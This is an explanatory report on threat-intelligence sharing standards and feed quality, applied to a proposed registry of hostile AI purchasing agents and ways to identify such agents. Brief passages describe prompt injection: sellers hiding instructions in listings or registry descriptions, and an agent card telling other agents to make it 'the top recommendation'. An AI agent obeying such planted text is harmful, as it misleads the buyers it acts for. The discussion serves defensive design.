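Requiring a minimum number of reports would create a worse problem for a registry of hostile agents. Security companies see attacks constantly, so they rarely lack something to submit. A small company whose purchasing agents met no fraud all month would have to leave the registry or accuse someone who might be innocent. The registry could instead require members to report the outcome of every purchase, good or bad. Honest members would then always have something to contribute, and the records would help distinguish a complaint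 about a seller with 2,000 successful sales from a complaint about one with three. But members would have to reveal who they buy from, which many companies would prefer to keep from competitors.

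## STIX and TAXII: a common format for threat information

A registry that collected the outcome of every purchase would need its members to describe purchases in the same way. Security teams likewise need a common way to describe attacks. One company might publish a malicious address in a blog post, another in a spreadsheet, and a third in a file that only its own products can read. Someone then has to find the address in each report and copy it into a firewall.

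STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for threat information, used by services such as CISA's AIS. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for submitting and collecting that information.

### From XML to JSON

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed STIX with the Department of Homeland Security and introduced it in 2012. The first version used XML, a text format that puts a label before and after each piece of information. That version let users nest objects inside other objects, so two companies could describe the same address with different structures. In the STIX data that Jin and colleagues collected, one service put each address inside the indicator, while another stored it separately and gave only a reference to it.

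OASIS, a body that publishes technical standards, later took over the format. It published an update of the old version, *STIX Version 1.2.1. Part 4* (2016), and released STIX 2 the following year. STIX 2 uses JSON, which is more compact and easier for programmers to work with. It also stores information as separate, linked objects. An indicator, the malware it detects and the relationship between them are three objects, so a company can link its own indicator to another company's description of the malware without rewriting it.

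The move from STIX 1 to STIX 2 took years. Of the 10.4 million objects that Jin and colleagues collected up to April 2023, 70% were in STIX 1, partly because their data went back to 2014. The two versions also need different TAXII servers, so a provider that wants to serve users of both has to run two servers. A registry of hostile agents that changed its format after launch could also have to bear the expense of supporting two formats.

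### One indicator, field by field

The current version, STIX 2.1, added new kinds of objects and made improvements based on experience with 2.0, according to OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 from CTI TC approved as a Committee Specification*. Suppose a software company discovers on 3 March that malware on its network is taking commands from the IP address 198.51.100.3. The table shows the main fields of an indicator the company could publish under the rules in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025).

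| Field | Example | Required? | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| id | A long unique code | Yes | Recognizing later versions |
| pattern | ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.3' | Yes | Finding the threat |
| pattern_type | stix | Yes | Reading the pattern |
| valid_from | 3 March, 08:00 | Yes | Freshness |
| valid_until | 10 March, 08:00 | No | Freshness |
| created | 3 March, 09:00 | Yes | Freshness |
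| modified | 3 March, 09:00 | Yes | Freshness |
| revoked | false | No | Freshness and precision |
| created_by_ref | The company's code | No | Precision |
| confidence | 80 | No | Precision |
| indicator_types | malicious-activity | No | Precision |
| description | "Sends commands to the malware" | No | Precision |

The pattern describes what security software should look for. It can be written in STIX's own language, which encloses patterns in square brackets, or as a rule in another language, such as Snort, which many network monitors already use.

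The company expects the attackers to abandon the address within a week, so it sets valid_until to 10 March. If it left that field out, the indicator would have no end date. Missing end dates can greatly reduce a list's precision. Suppose a source adds 1,000 addresses a day, each hostile for a week, and its users never delete any. After a year they hold 365,000 entries, but only 7,000 are still hostile, so the list's precision is about 2%. With correct end dates, they would hold only the 7,000 hostile addresses.

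None of the four dates has to be the date of the attack. The company can set "created" to whatever time it considers most appropriate, such as when it saved the report or when it shared it. It can also record when it saw the malicious traffic by adding a separate observation object and linking the indicator to it, but it doesn't have to.

Confidence is a score from 0 to 100 for how sure the company is that its information is correct. A recipient could block every address with a score of 80 or more and send the rest to an analyst. But companies may score the same evidence differently, so recipients would also need to know who made the report and how often that company had been right. The created_by_ref field shows who made the report by pointing to an object that describes the company. A company that wants to stay anonymous can leave the field out.

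If the address is still active on 9 March, the company can publish a new version with the same id, a later "modified" time and a later end date. Recipients keep the version with the latest "modified" time, even if an older one arrives after it.

The company can revoke an indicator it no longer considers valid. If the address turns out to belong to a harmless update server, the company publishes a final version of the indicator with "revoked" set to true. This is permanent, so if attackers later take over that server, the company has to create a new indicator. OASIS lets recipients decide what to do with a revoked indicator. Most would presumably stop blocking the address, but they have to receive the revocation first.

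Anonymous sharing makes corrections harder to pass on. Only an indicator's creator can revoke it, and anyone who changes an indicator before passing it on has to give it a new id and becomes the creator of the new one. So when a sharing center removes a bank's name from a report, it creates a separate indicator. If the bank later revokes the original, the center's indicator remains valid until the center revokes it too. A registry that hid its members' names would need a reliable way to pass on their corrections, or an innocent seller could stay listed after its accuser had withdrawn the complaint.

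### How a client collects what is new

A TAXII server stores indicators in collections. The rules in OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) let a client, which is the recipient's software, ask for whatever the server has added since its last visit:

1. The client requests everything added to the collection after a certain time, such as 09:30.
2. The server replies with the oldest matching objects first, up to a limit. It also gives the time when it added the last of them and says whether there are more.
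3. The client repeats the request from that point until it has everything.
4. It saves the time of the last addition and starts from there on its next visit.

By default, a TAXII server sends only the latest version of each object. Because a revocation is a new version, a client that keeps polling the server should receive it. But a server may delete objects at any time. A client that requests only additions would not detect a deletion, so it could keep blocking an address that the server no longer lists.

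The time in step 1 is when the server added the object, regardless of the dates inside the object. If someone submits an indicator this morning for an attack that ended in January, the client receives it as new. This may be one reason the Treasury center complained about late information from CISA. The client can check valid_until, but only if the sender filled it in.

Delay can occur at several points. Suppose malware first contacts its server at 02:00, and the company notices at 08:00 and submits the server's address as an indicator at 09:00. The TAXII server may accept the submission and process it later. Bret Jordan, in *TAXII X headers*, an email to the committee that wrote the protocol, pointed out that an object may also wait on the server for analysis before it enters a collection. Suppose the indicator enters the collection at 09:40. A client that checks hourly at half past collects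 it at 10:30, and the recipient's firewall starts using it at 10:45. By then the malicious address has been active for almost nine hours. Six of those hours passed before the company noticed the malware, and only 50 minutes came from waiting for the client's next check.

TAXII's designers planned "channels" that would send new information to subscribers immediately. Version 2.1 reserves the name but does not define how channels work, so clients have to check the server repeatedly for updates. A collection's basic description doesn't show whether the collection contains anything new. *Proposal of additions for TAXII 2.2*, a user's email to OASIS, suggests including the dates of the first and last additions in that description.

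The oldest-first order can also delay the newest warnings for a new client. If a collection holds 5 million indicators and the server sends 1,000 at a time, a full download takes 5,000 requests. At one request per second, the newest warnings would arrive after about 83 minutes. The client can avoid this by first requesting only the last day's additions.

Agents that downloaded a registry this way could check a seller without revealing the purchase to the registry's operator, which they could not do with blocklist-style lookups. However, each agent would keep blocking a seller removed from the registry until the agent next updated its copy.

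### What ten public sources shared

Jin and colleagues examined how people use STIX and found 84 services connected with the format. Of these, 23 were inaccessible, 19 were closed or charged a fee, and 32 used STIX without publishing any data. The remaining ten published 10.4 million objects between 31 October 2014 and 10 April 2023, or about 6.4 million excluding duplicates. Most of the duplicates were repeats within a single source. Only about 4% of the data appeared in more than one source.

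The supply was concentrated, as in AIS. One source, Hail a TAXII, provided 37% of all objects and then stopped in June 2022.

The ten sources published an average of 2,063 different objects a day. The researchers compare this with the 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that the testing company AV-TEST records daily, and conclude that the volume is far too low. This probably exaggerates the gap, because attackers can automatically generate slightly different copies of the same program. One kind of ransomware produced a new variant every 15 seconds. A warning about the server that controls all the copies could be more useful than thousands of file hashes.

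According to the researchers, malware signatures and URLs (web addresses) made up more than 90% of the data. Their own sample of 672,985 indicators from 2020 and 2021 suggests a lower share for those years, with URLs and file hashes making up about 70% and domain names most of the rest. Either way, the sources published very little about who was behind an attack or how it worked.

#### Speed

The researchers compared how quickly URLs appeared in STIX data and on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and URLs with many security companies' tools. About 72% appeared in STIX data on the same day or earlier. This is encouraging, although a URL could appear late on both.

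File hashes took much longer to appear. Only two of the ten sources had the first known samples of Mirai, malware that took over internet-connected devices, and WannaCry, a ransomware program, though some of the others started later. Mirai's hash took 43 days to appear in one and 55 in the other, and WannaCry's took 109 and 96. Later variants took 10 to 50 days on average. The researchers cite earlier work in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, so many of these warnings would have been useless for blocking. They could still help a company check whether it had been infected months earlier.

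The paper also says that producers share data within two to four days of an incident, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers tested whether the daily number of STIX objects tended to rise after days with more incident reports, and found some sign of a rise two to four days after reports on Malpedia, a malware reference site. This does not show that the new objects described the same incidents.

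#### Accuracy

The study found that 19% of threat-actor objects, which should name the group behind an attack, named malware or a technique instead. This is a problem for software that sorts reports by attacker. But only 1,442 of the more than 6 million objects in the data were threat-actor objects, so about 270 had this error.

The second is that only 0.09% of indicators included rules for detecting an attack. This figure covers the old format, where such rules were optional. Almost all of those indicators did contain an address, hash or similar item that software could search for, and STIX 2 requires every indicator to have a pattern. But most of the old indicators lacked a rule that could recognize an attack after the attacker had changed address.

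The researchers also checked the listed items in VirusTotal, where at least one tool flagged 97% of the URLs, 78% of the files, 51% of the IP addresses and 40% of the domains as malicious. They used the latest scan results, so some of the unflagged IP addresses may have been hostile when they were listed but harmless by the time of the check. An end date would have helped to distinguish outdated entries from mistaken ones.

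Of the 2.3 million STIX 2 indicators, only 1.43% included an expiry date (valid_until) and 10.2% identified their creator. Only 2.68% included the "revoked" field, and some of those may have set it to false. The researchers found 18 of the 23 possible fields in use, and their list does not include confidence. The fields that would help a recipient decide whether to trust an indicator, and when to stop using it, were therefore usually missing.

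Jin and colleagues recommend that producers identify themselves, partly because named producers seemed more accurate. VirusTotal's tools flagged 99.8% of URLs from named producers and 78% of URLs from unnamed ones. But all of the URLs from named producers came from PhishTank, a service that collects reports of fake login pages, so the difference may reflect how carefully PhishTank checks its reports. The comparison would also be partly circular if any of VirusTotal's tools used PhishTank's data.

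### What public data can show about private sharing

The study leaves out the 19 services that were closed or charged a fee, and anything companies send each other directly. These could be better or worse than public sources. Members of a small group may share details they would never publish, such as which of their systems an attacker reached. A company that sells a feed also has a commercial reason to check it, although paid feeds have their own problems.

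Volume is the hardest thing to infer. AIS's public collection, which requires participants to sign up despite its name, received almost 5 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, whereas the ten open sources took more than eight years to publish 6.4 million objects.

Missing background is more likely to affect both public and private sharing. Jin and colleagues found that different sources used different fields even for the same threat, probably because their web forms offered different options and defaults. A company that uses the same software for private reports may leave the same fields empty. AIS participants also complained about missing background, which suggests that restricting access alone doesn't solve the problem. A few sharing centers could test this better by counting how many of their indicators have an end date, a confidence score and a named or pseudonymous source.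 They could publish those totals without revealing any report.

The study also did not follow what recipients did with the data, so it can't show how many attacks the indicators stopped.

### Could STIX describe an AI agent?

STIX can already represent part of a report about a hostile agent. An identity object can describe a company or person, and an indicator's pattern can match the domain where a seller publishes its listings. If those listings contain hidden instructions for buyers' agents, the indicator can link to an object that describes the technique.

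Fraud is harder to describe. STIX 2.1 has an incident object, but OASIS calls it a stub, and its only specific fields are a name and a description. A buyer who paid $600 for a phone that never arrived would have to put the price, the payment date and the seller's excuse into the description, where software couldn't easily compare them with other complaints. The April 2025 revision did not change this. It mostly corrected errors and added a few terms to standard lists, none of them about AI agents.

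OASIS allows anyone to extend the format by adding fields to an existing object or creating a new kind of object. Anyone who does so must identify themselves as the extension's author. OASIS suggests the incident object as a starting point for extensions. A registry could add fields for the agent's public key, its operator, the platform where the sale took place, the amount paid and whether the goods arrived.

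The main weakness of this approach is that software can comply with STIX without supporting extensions. If the seller's only identifier were in an extension, a firewall or purchasing agent that didn't support it might have nothing to match. Putting a domain or web address in the standard pattern and using the extension for details would be safer. This works only for sellers with their own address, not for those that share a marketplace's domain.

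The 18 fields that Jin and colleagues found in use also included no extensions. Extensions could still work, because a registry could refuse any report that lacked the fields it needed. For a complaint against a seller, those should probably include the date of the sale, an expiry date and a code that lets the registry trace the reporter. Compulsory fields make the form longer, and some victims will not bother to finish it. But AI agents could fill in most of it from their records of the purchase, which would remove much of the work that discouraged small organizations from contributing to AIS.

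Language models could also help with information that people put in the wrong place. Among STIX 2 indicators that mentioned a method of attack, 98% did so only in the free-text description. When Jin and colleagues wrote, the best tools for turning such text into structured data scored around 80% on a standard measure that penalizes both missed and incorrect items, and current models can probably do better.

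However, letting an agent read those descriptions creates a new risk. A hostile seller could file a report with instructions hidden in its description, and so reach every agent that consults the registry. The agent's software should therefore check the seller against the pattern and pass only the result to the model, leaving the free text for people or for a separate system that cannot make payments.

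## How far threat-intelligence feeds agree

A common format makes it easier to compare two feeds entry by entry, but not to count the attackers that both leave out. Nobody has the full list of attackers needed to calculate a feed's coverage. But when two companies collect data separately, the less their entries overlap, the more attackers both have probably missed.

### Estimating how many attackers are missing

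Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by capture–recapture. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another 100 a week later. If 10 of the second 100 have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000.

Suppose feed A has 1,000 entries, feed B has 800, and 40 entries are in both. Feed A therefore contains 5% of B's entries. If B's entries are a fair sample of all attackers, A also contains about 5% of all attackers, which puts the total at 20,000:

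total = entries in A × entries in B / shared entries = 1,000 × 800 / 40 = 20,000.

By the same reasoning, B covers 4%. The two feeds together have 1,760 different entries, or 8.8% of the total, so a company that uses both still misses more than 90% of attackers.

The estimate is rough even when the method suits the data. Chance alone could easily have made the number of shared entries 28 or 52 instead of 40, which would change the estimated total to about 29,000 or 15,000.

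A bigger problem is that the method assumes an attacker on one feed is just as likely as any other attacker to be on the other feed. This assumption fails if the feeds collect their data from the same places, or from very different ones. The true total is 20,000 in every row of the table, so A's true coverage is always 5%.

| Where the feeds collect data | Shared entries | Estimated total | A's estimated coverage |
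|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the same quarter of the internet | 160 | 5,000 | 20% |
| Independently, across the whole internet | 40 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Mostly in different places | 4 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

In the top row, the estimate leaves out the 15,000 attackers in the three quarters of the internet that neither feed monitors, so both companies would look four times as good as they are. In the bottom row, they look ten times worse than they are, perhaps because A mostly monitors banks and B mostly monitors hospitals.

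Mistakes in the feeds also distort the result, because two feeds will rarely make the same mistake. If half of each feed's entries were innocent and all 40 shared entries were hostile, the calculation should use 500 and 400 entries. The estimated total would fall to 5,000, and A's coverage would double to 10%.

### What 55 feeds had in common

Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were public, some came from companies that shared data through a Facebook platform, and others came from two commercial services. The researchers sorted the address feeds into six kinds by what an entry was supposed to mean. For instance, "scan" feeds list machines that probe other machines for weaknesses, and "brute-force" feeds list machines that try to guess passwords.

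The feeds differed widely in volume. The largest scan feed had 425,967 addresses and the smallest had 1,572. Larger feeds were not consistently faster or more accurate.

Most entries appeared in only one feed of their kind. The share was 73% for scan addresses, 88% for brute-force addresses, and over 97% for malware, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws. The biggest hash feed, from Facebook's platform, had 944,257 hashes, and more than 99.99% of them were in none of the other seven.

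Where feeds did overlap, it was hard to tell why. A much larger feed contained 93% of the addresses in one small brute-force feed, and had published 88% of those shared addresses first. The small feed's operator may have copied the larger feed, or both feeds may have detected the same busy attackers.

To measure accuracy, the researchers looked for entries that were almost certainly wrong or unsafe to block:

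- Thirteen of the 47 address feeds had more than 1% of addresses that no traffic could have reached in the week before the feed listed them. In one spam feed it was 78.7%, though probably on purpose, because some spam lists include addresses that criminals own but are not using.
- Twenty-one feeds included addresses that belonged to popular websites, among them GitHub and Dropbox.
- One commercial malware feed included 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which carry traffic for thousands of websites. A company that blocked them would lose access to many harmless sites.

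This method finds only the most obvious mistakes. If a feed lists an innocent household's address, nothing in these tests would reveal it.

Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2016 data from the same feeds. The public STIX sources in a newer study by Jin and colleagues also had little data in common. *Analyzing a Third-Party Threat Feed Portfolio*, an undated post by the web-filtering company DNSFilter, reports little overlap between most of the feeds the company examined. A few pairs overlapped heavily, which DNSFilter attributes to feeds tracking the same attackers or possibly to data-sharing agreements.

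### Comparing feeds with a nearly complete record

Scanning is one of the few threats for which a nearly complete list exists. Many scanners try addresses more or less indiscriminately, so anyone who monitors enough addresses will eventually detect most of them. The University of California, San Diego runs a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so scanners are easy to pick out.

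In the first three months of 2018, the telescope recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses. All the scan feeds together listed 425,286 addresses in that period, and 363,799 of these were in the telescope's data, which is less than 2% of the scanners it recorded. The feeds covered the busiest scanners better, but still listed only about 10% of those that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

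Capture–recapture puts the total at about 24 million scanning addresses, of which the telescope recorded 86%. This estimate is probably better than one from two ordinary feeds, because the telescope's data came from a separate and far larger source. It could still be too low, because both the telescope and the feeds may miss a scanner that probes only a few chosen companies.

A feed that misses 98% of scanners doesn't necessarily miss 98% of the harm, because many scanners only look for flaws that well-run companies fixed years ago.

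The researchers also used the telescope to measure delay. In most scan feeds, the typical address appeared one to three days after it first reached the telescope. In the slowest feed, the delay was almost nine days.

### What expensive services add

The commercial services in that study cost $1,000 to $10,000 a year. The market leaders charge $100,000 to $650,000, and their licenses forbid customers to share the data with researchers. *A different cup of TI?* compares two market leaders' indicators from the second half of 2018 with one month's data from four free feeds. To get access to the paid data, one member of the research team worked as an intern at an organization that subscribed to both services.

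The two subscriptions covered the same topics, but the services had only 44 indicators in common, which was 13% of the smaller service's entries and 1.3% of the larger one's. If the services collected their data independently, the capture–recapture estimate is that the smaller one covered 1.3% of the threats, the larger one 13%, and both together about 14%. On that estimate, buying the smaller service as well as the larger would have added only about one percentage point of coverage.

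Neither service shared even 1% of its indicators with any free feed. This could mean the services find threats that free feeds miss, which is what customers hope to pay for. But the paid services were not obviously faster. Only 13 indicators appeared in both a paid service and a free feed, and at most half of those appeared in the paid service first.

A high overlap between feeds can be misleading. Among the free feeds, AlienVault contained 83% of the addresses on CINSscore, which in turn contained 78% of AlienVault's. This overlap is much more likely to come from copying than from excellent coverage, because the researchers had deliberately chosen feeds whose data other feeds often reuse. If coverage explained the overlap, each feed would cover about 80% of all threats and the internet would have only about 72,000 hostile addresses, but the telescope had recorded millions of scanners earlier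 that year.

### What customers pay for

Only three of the 14 professionals the researchers interviewed mentioned price. One led a threat-intelligence team at a bank that spent €1–1.5 million a year on six or seven staff and their tools. He thought two or three feeds at €115,000 to €135,000 each were "not so bad for a bank". Prices depend heavily on negotiation, and another customer had talked a vendor down by a factor of ten.

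All 14 valued context, meaning information that helps them understand and explain an alert. A manager at a company that monitors other firms' networks described having to phone customers at two in the morning about alerts that often turned out to be false. Customers then want to know why the system raised the alert, and an IP address alone doesn't explain it. Vendors also write reports on particular groups of attackers, and customers can typically send a vendor's analysts about ten questions a year.

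Half of the interviewees mentioned coverage, but they meant whether a service dealt with threats to their own organization, not what share of an attacker's machines it had found. Two had dropped a vendor that mostly reported on a different industry. The head of one security team said a paid source had negative value because his analysts spent so much time on its false alarms.

These priorities make sense for a team with few analysts, but they give vendors little reason to improve coverage. Customers who choose feeds with few false alarms may end up with small feeds that miss a great deal, and a missed attack is much harder to notice than a false alarm. In Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, Xander Bouwman, the study's lead author, says that sellers know what they are selling but buyers don't know what they are buying. The study suggests that vendors may not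 know how much they miss either.

After an advanced group attacked one bank, the bank tested four vendors by asking what they knew about the group and comparing their answers with its own evidence. One vendor knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times before it settled on those two. Companies with AI purchasing agents could test a registry similarly by checking how many of the sellers that had cheated them were already on it. They would learn little from this about sellers they had never dealt with.

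### Do feeds miss most threats, or watch different ones?

Feeds may overlap little because each misses most of the threats it is meant to list, which would leave buyers badly exposed whichever one they chose. Another plausible explanation is that each feed is thorough but covers different threats, in which case a hospital could buy one that specializes in attacks on hospitals and be fairly safe.

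The scan data is the best evidence that feeds miss most threats. Together, the feeds listed less than 2% of the scanners. Differences in what the feeds monitor can't easily explain this, because scanners contact addresses all over the internet.

Both expensive services claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, so their indicators for each group can be compared. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both services, depending on the type of indicator. The highest figure for any group was 21%. The overlap may be low partly because a group can use different servers against different victims, and each vendor mainly sees attacks on its own customers. The vendors also use their own names for the groups, which the researchers matched using a list maintained by a well-known security expert. Any mistake in that list would make the overlap look smaller.

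Evidence also suggests that feeds record different threats. Feeds overlapped much more on scanning and password guessing, which hit almost everyone, than on malware and botnets. Data from Facebook's platform often included a threat before the telescope or VirusTotal recorded it, perhaps because some attackers specifically target Facebook.

Both explanations are probably partly right. For scanning, the feeds clearly miss most of what they are supposed to list. For targeted attacks, nobody has a record comparable to the telescope's, so a specialized feed could be much better than its overlap with other feeds suggests.

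Buying several feeds can still leave most threats uncovered. *A different cup of TI?* cites a survey in which organizations combined 7.7 sources of threat intelligence on average. Eight independent feeds that each covered 5% of threats would together cover about a third. Their false positives would also add up, as they did when Sinha and colleagues combined email blocklists.

### A volunteer community during the pandemic

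Companies could also pool what they know. Commercial rivalry and free-riding normally get in the way, but in March 2020 many security professionals were willing to give their work away. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join, and anyone could use its blocklist for free. More than 4,000 people and organizations signed up within three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, joined as observers and measured what the coalition achieved.

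Of the 738 people in the group set up for submitting indicators, only 47 submitted any, and ten people made 90% of the submissions. The two most active submitted on a fixed schedule, using lists of newly registered domains and website certificates. By contrast, the blocklist's users came from more than 60,000 IP addresses. Most of its entries came from security companies, including Symantec, Microsoft and some that asked to remain anonymous.

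Few of the volunteers' submissions reached the blocklist, because of how the coalition checked them. Volunteers examined each one by hand at first, but that soon became impossible, as the coalition was processing more than 100 million pieces of data a day, according to Krebs on Security (2020). It switched to VirusTotal's 84 automated scanners and published a domain if at least ten flagged it. Volunteers were supposed to review domains with slightly fewer detections, but there were probably too many to get through.

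A domain had to be flagged by ten of the 84 scanners to be listed. Only 23 scanners detected more than 5% of the domains on the list, so in practice a domain needed the agreement of almost half the useful scanners and was already widely known by the time it was listed. Only about 5% of the domains that volunteers submitted made it onto the blocklist, where they accounted for little more than 1% of the entries.

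The rule also changed what the list contained. In the early weeks, when people checked the domains, up to 73% of them contained words related to the pandemic. Over the whole period to July 2020, the figure was 2.6%, slightly less than the share that contained the word "whatsapp". Most entries were ordinary phishing sites that existing scanners could recognize.

The list seemed to contain few mistakes. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 domains within four hours of their listing and judged only three to be legitimate, although 71% of the sites were already unavailable and could not be judged. A sample of the same size from a rival list by the company DomainTools contained three times as much pandemic-related abuse, but 13% of the sites in that sample were legitimate, including a supplier of welding hardware in Wuhan.

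The researchers measured how much of the coalition's list was new by checking whether anyone had already acted against each domain, for example by shutting it down or adding it to the warnings that web browsers show. Someone had done so for 58.4% of all the domains, but for only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. The coalition was therefore most useful on the pandemic, the subject it had been founded to cover, although pandemic-related domains made up a tiny part of its list. Quad9, a free service that blocks harmful domains, blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains before it started using the list in May 2020 and nearly all of them afterwards.

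It's hard to say how many pandemic-related threats the coalition missed, because scanners disagreed about which domains were malicious. The researchers found three million domains that contained a relevant word. At least ten scanners flagged 610 of these, and the coalition had listed 535 of the 610. At least one scanner flagged 188,305, but most of those had a single detection, nearly always from the same company's scanner, and many may have been harmless. The real number of malicious domains lies somewhere between 610 and 188,305, so the coalition's coverage could be anything from very good to negligible.

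In June the coalition introduced a tool that let every member check submissions, but by then most volunteers had stopped taking part. Bouwman and colleagues think the tool could have worked if it had arrived sooner. PhishTank has long relied on its users' votes and requires several people to check each reported site.

A registry of hostile agents could repeat the coalition's mistake if it listed a seller only after several existing fraud databases had done so. It would rarely list an honest seller, but buyers would learn little from it that they couldn't already find out. If it instead required confirmation from a second buyer, it could list sellers that no database contains yet.

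## What identifies an AI agent well enough to list it

Two buyers can confirm each other's complaints only if they can tell that they dealt with the same seller. Email blocklists mostly identify senders by IP address, which several people may share or use at different times. An AI agent also has a name, a signing key, a payment account and an operator, so a hostile-agent registry has more identifiers to choose from. The ideal identifier would be hard for a cheat to replace and not shared with any innocent party.

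### What a registry could list

The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Identifier | What it costs a cheat to replace | Innocent parties who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A few cents and a few minutes | Up to thousands of an internet provider's customers |
| Domain | About $10 a year | Usually none, but every seller on a marketplace's domain |
| Signing key | Nothing | Usually none, unless a platform signs for all its customers |
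| Payment account | Nothing for a cryptocurrency wallet, an identity check for a bank account | Usually none, unless a payment company collects for many sellers |
| Agent name | Nothing | Anyone who chose the same name |
| Underlying model | A change of settings | Everyone else who uses the model |
| Operator | A new company or a stolen identity | The operator's honest agents |
| Pattern of behavior | New wording or different software | Honest agents that run on the same software |

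A signing key is a secret number that an agent uses to prove it sent a message. Usually only one party has it, so listing a key rarely harms anyone else, but a scammer can make a new one in less than a second. An operator's identity is harder to replace, but if an operator runs 5,000 agents and attackers hijack one, listing the operator also blocks the other 4,999.

A registry could record several identifiers in one entry. If a listed seller changes its domain, key and name but still has customers pay into the same bank account, the account would still match the entry. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, web address, software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behavior. The record should also carry over between software versions, or a dishonest seller could escape its listing by installing an update.

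The underlying model is the worst identifier to list. Suppose 30% of the million counterparties in the earlier example use the same model, and the 1,000 hostile ones use it at the same rate. Listing the model would block 300 hostile parties and 299,700 innocent ones, a precision of 0.1%, which is no better than picking counterparties at random. Even if 90% of the hostile parties used the model, precision would be only 0.3%, and the hostile parties could switch to another model the same day.

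Two agents on the same model can also behave in fundamentally different ways if they have different instructions, as the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, points out in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). For example, one seller may tell its agent to describe goods honestly while another tells the same model to lie. Buyers would also struggle to find out which model a seller uses, since A2A agent cards have no field for it.

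Some researchers are trying to recognize agents by their behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) provides a test website and a logging system for fingerprinting agents that browse the web, and *FP-Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem. A fingerprint could still work after an agent changed its name and key. But if it identifies the software rather than the person using it, listing it would also block that software's honest users. Fraud itself is harder to disguise, because a fraudulent seller has to keep taking money for goods it doesn't deliver, but buyers discover this only after they have paid.

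### A2A agent cards

An agent's owner usually publishes its A2A card on the agent's own domain and can sign it. Signing software puts the card's text into a standard order, computes a signature with the owner's private key and attaches it to the card. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. This helps against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work.

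Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that a signature protects the card's text but doesn't establish who issued it. An attacker can copy a card and sign it with a different key, and the signature will be valid, so the client still has to know which key belongs to the company it wants to deal with. An attacker could also leave the signature out, since the A2A specification still made signing optional as of 2 November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A2A also has no standard agent directory, so companies have to build or buy their own.

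*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million domains for A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. The search probably missed agents on subdomains and inside company networks, but public use of A2A still looks small. The paper does not report how many of the cards were signed.

Two people read all 310 cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included a message to other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers judged only the text, so they could have missed fraudsters whose cards looked benign.

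The researchers also tested whether language models could do this checking. GPT-5.5, which agreed most closely with the human reviewers, flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also 14 of the benign ones. It may be accurate enough to choose which cards a person should read, but it makes too many mistakes to list agents automatically.

An attacker can also break into an honest company's website and replace its card, which would make the domain dangerous for a few hours or days. A registry would need to warn buyers about the domain without calling the company a fraudster, and remove the warning soon after the company repaired its site.

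### Signed web requests

Agent cards mainly describe agents that offer a service. Web Bot Auth lets a website identify the agents that visit it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with its private key and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the public keys and checks the signature.
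4. If the signature is valid, the website treats the web address as the agent's identifier, which it can log, limit or block.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document, dated 1 September 2026, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, so the details may change.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that web address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether anyone authorized the request. The draft also doesn't stop an agent from abandoning its web address and setting up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

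For a registry, the web address is a better identifier than the key, because operators should change keys regularly and can do so without changing the address. But an operator can publish keys at many addresses on one domain. If the registry lists only one address, a dishonest operator can switch to another. If it lists the whole domain, it may block other customers of the same hosting company. IPv6 blocklists involve a similar choice between listing too little and too much. The draft's default method allows only one fixed location per host name, which helps, but a domain's owner can still create new subdomains for free.

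A signed request can also be misleading evidence of who sent it. If a thief steals an honest operator's key, the thief's requests appear to come from the operator. The operator can remove the key from its list, but websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies, which takes up to 24 hours with the draft's example settings. The minimum signature also covers the website's name but not the request's content, so someone who intercepts a request could reuse its signature on that website with different content until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A registry should therefore ask for more evidence than a single signed request before it lists an operator.

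A missing signature shows nothing about the sender, since most web requests have none. The draft also provides no way for website operators to share their assessments of an agent with each other.

### ERC-8004 identities and reputations

ERC-8004 lets people share opinions about agents. It was still a draft proposal in June 2026, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), although its identity and feedback registries were already running on several blockchains.

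*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined 173,473 identities registered on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service. The researchers did not establish how many of those services worked. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that found many registrations but little activity.

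By 1 September the same three chains had about 456,000 identities, based on the counts in *Web3 x AI Agents*. Some people seem to register many agents, each from a different account, perhaps to collect free tokens that projects give to early users. Others register many agents from one account. Limiting each account to one agent would stop only the second group.

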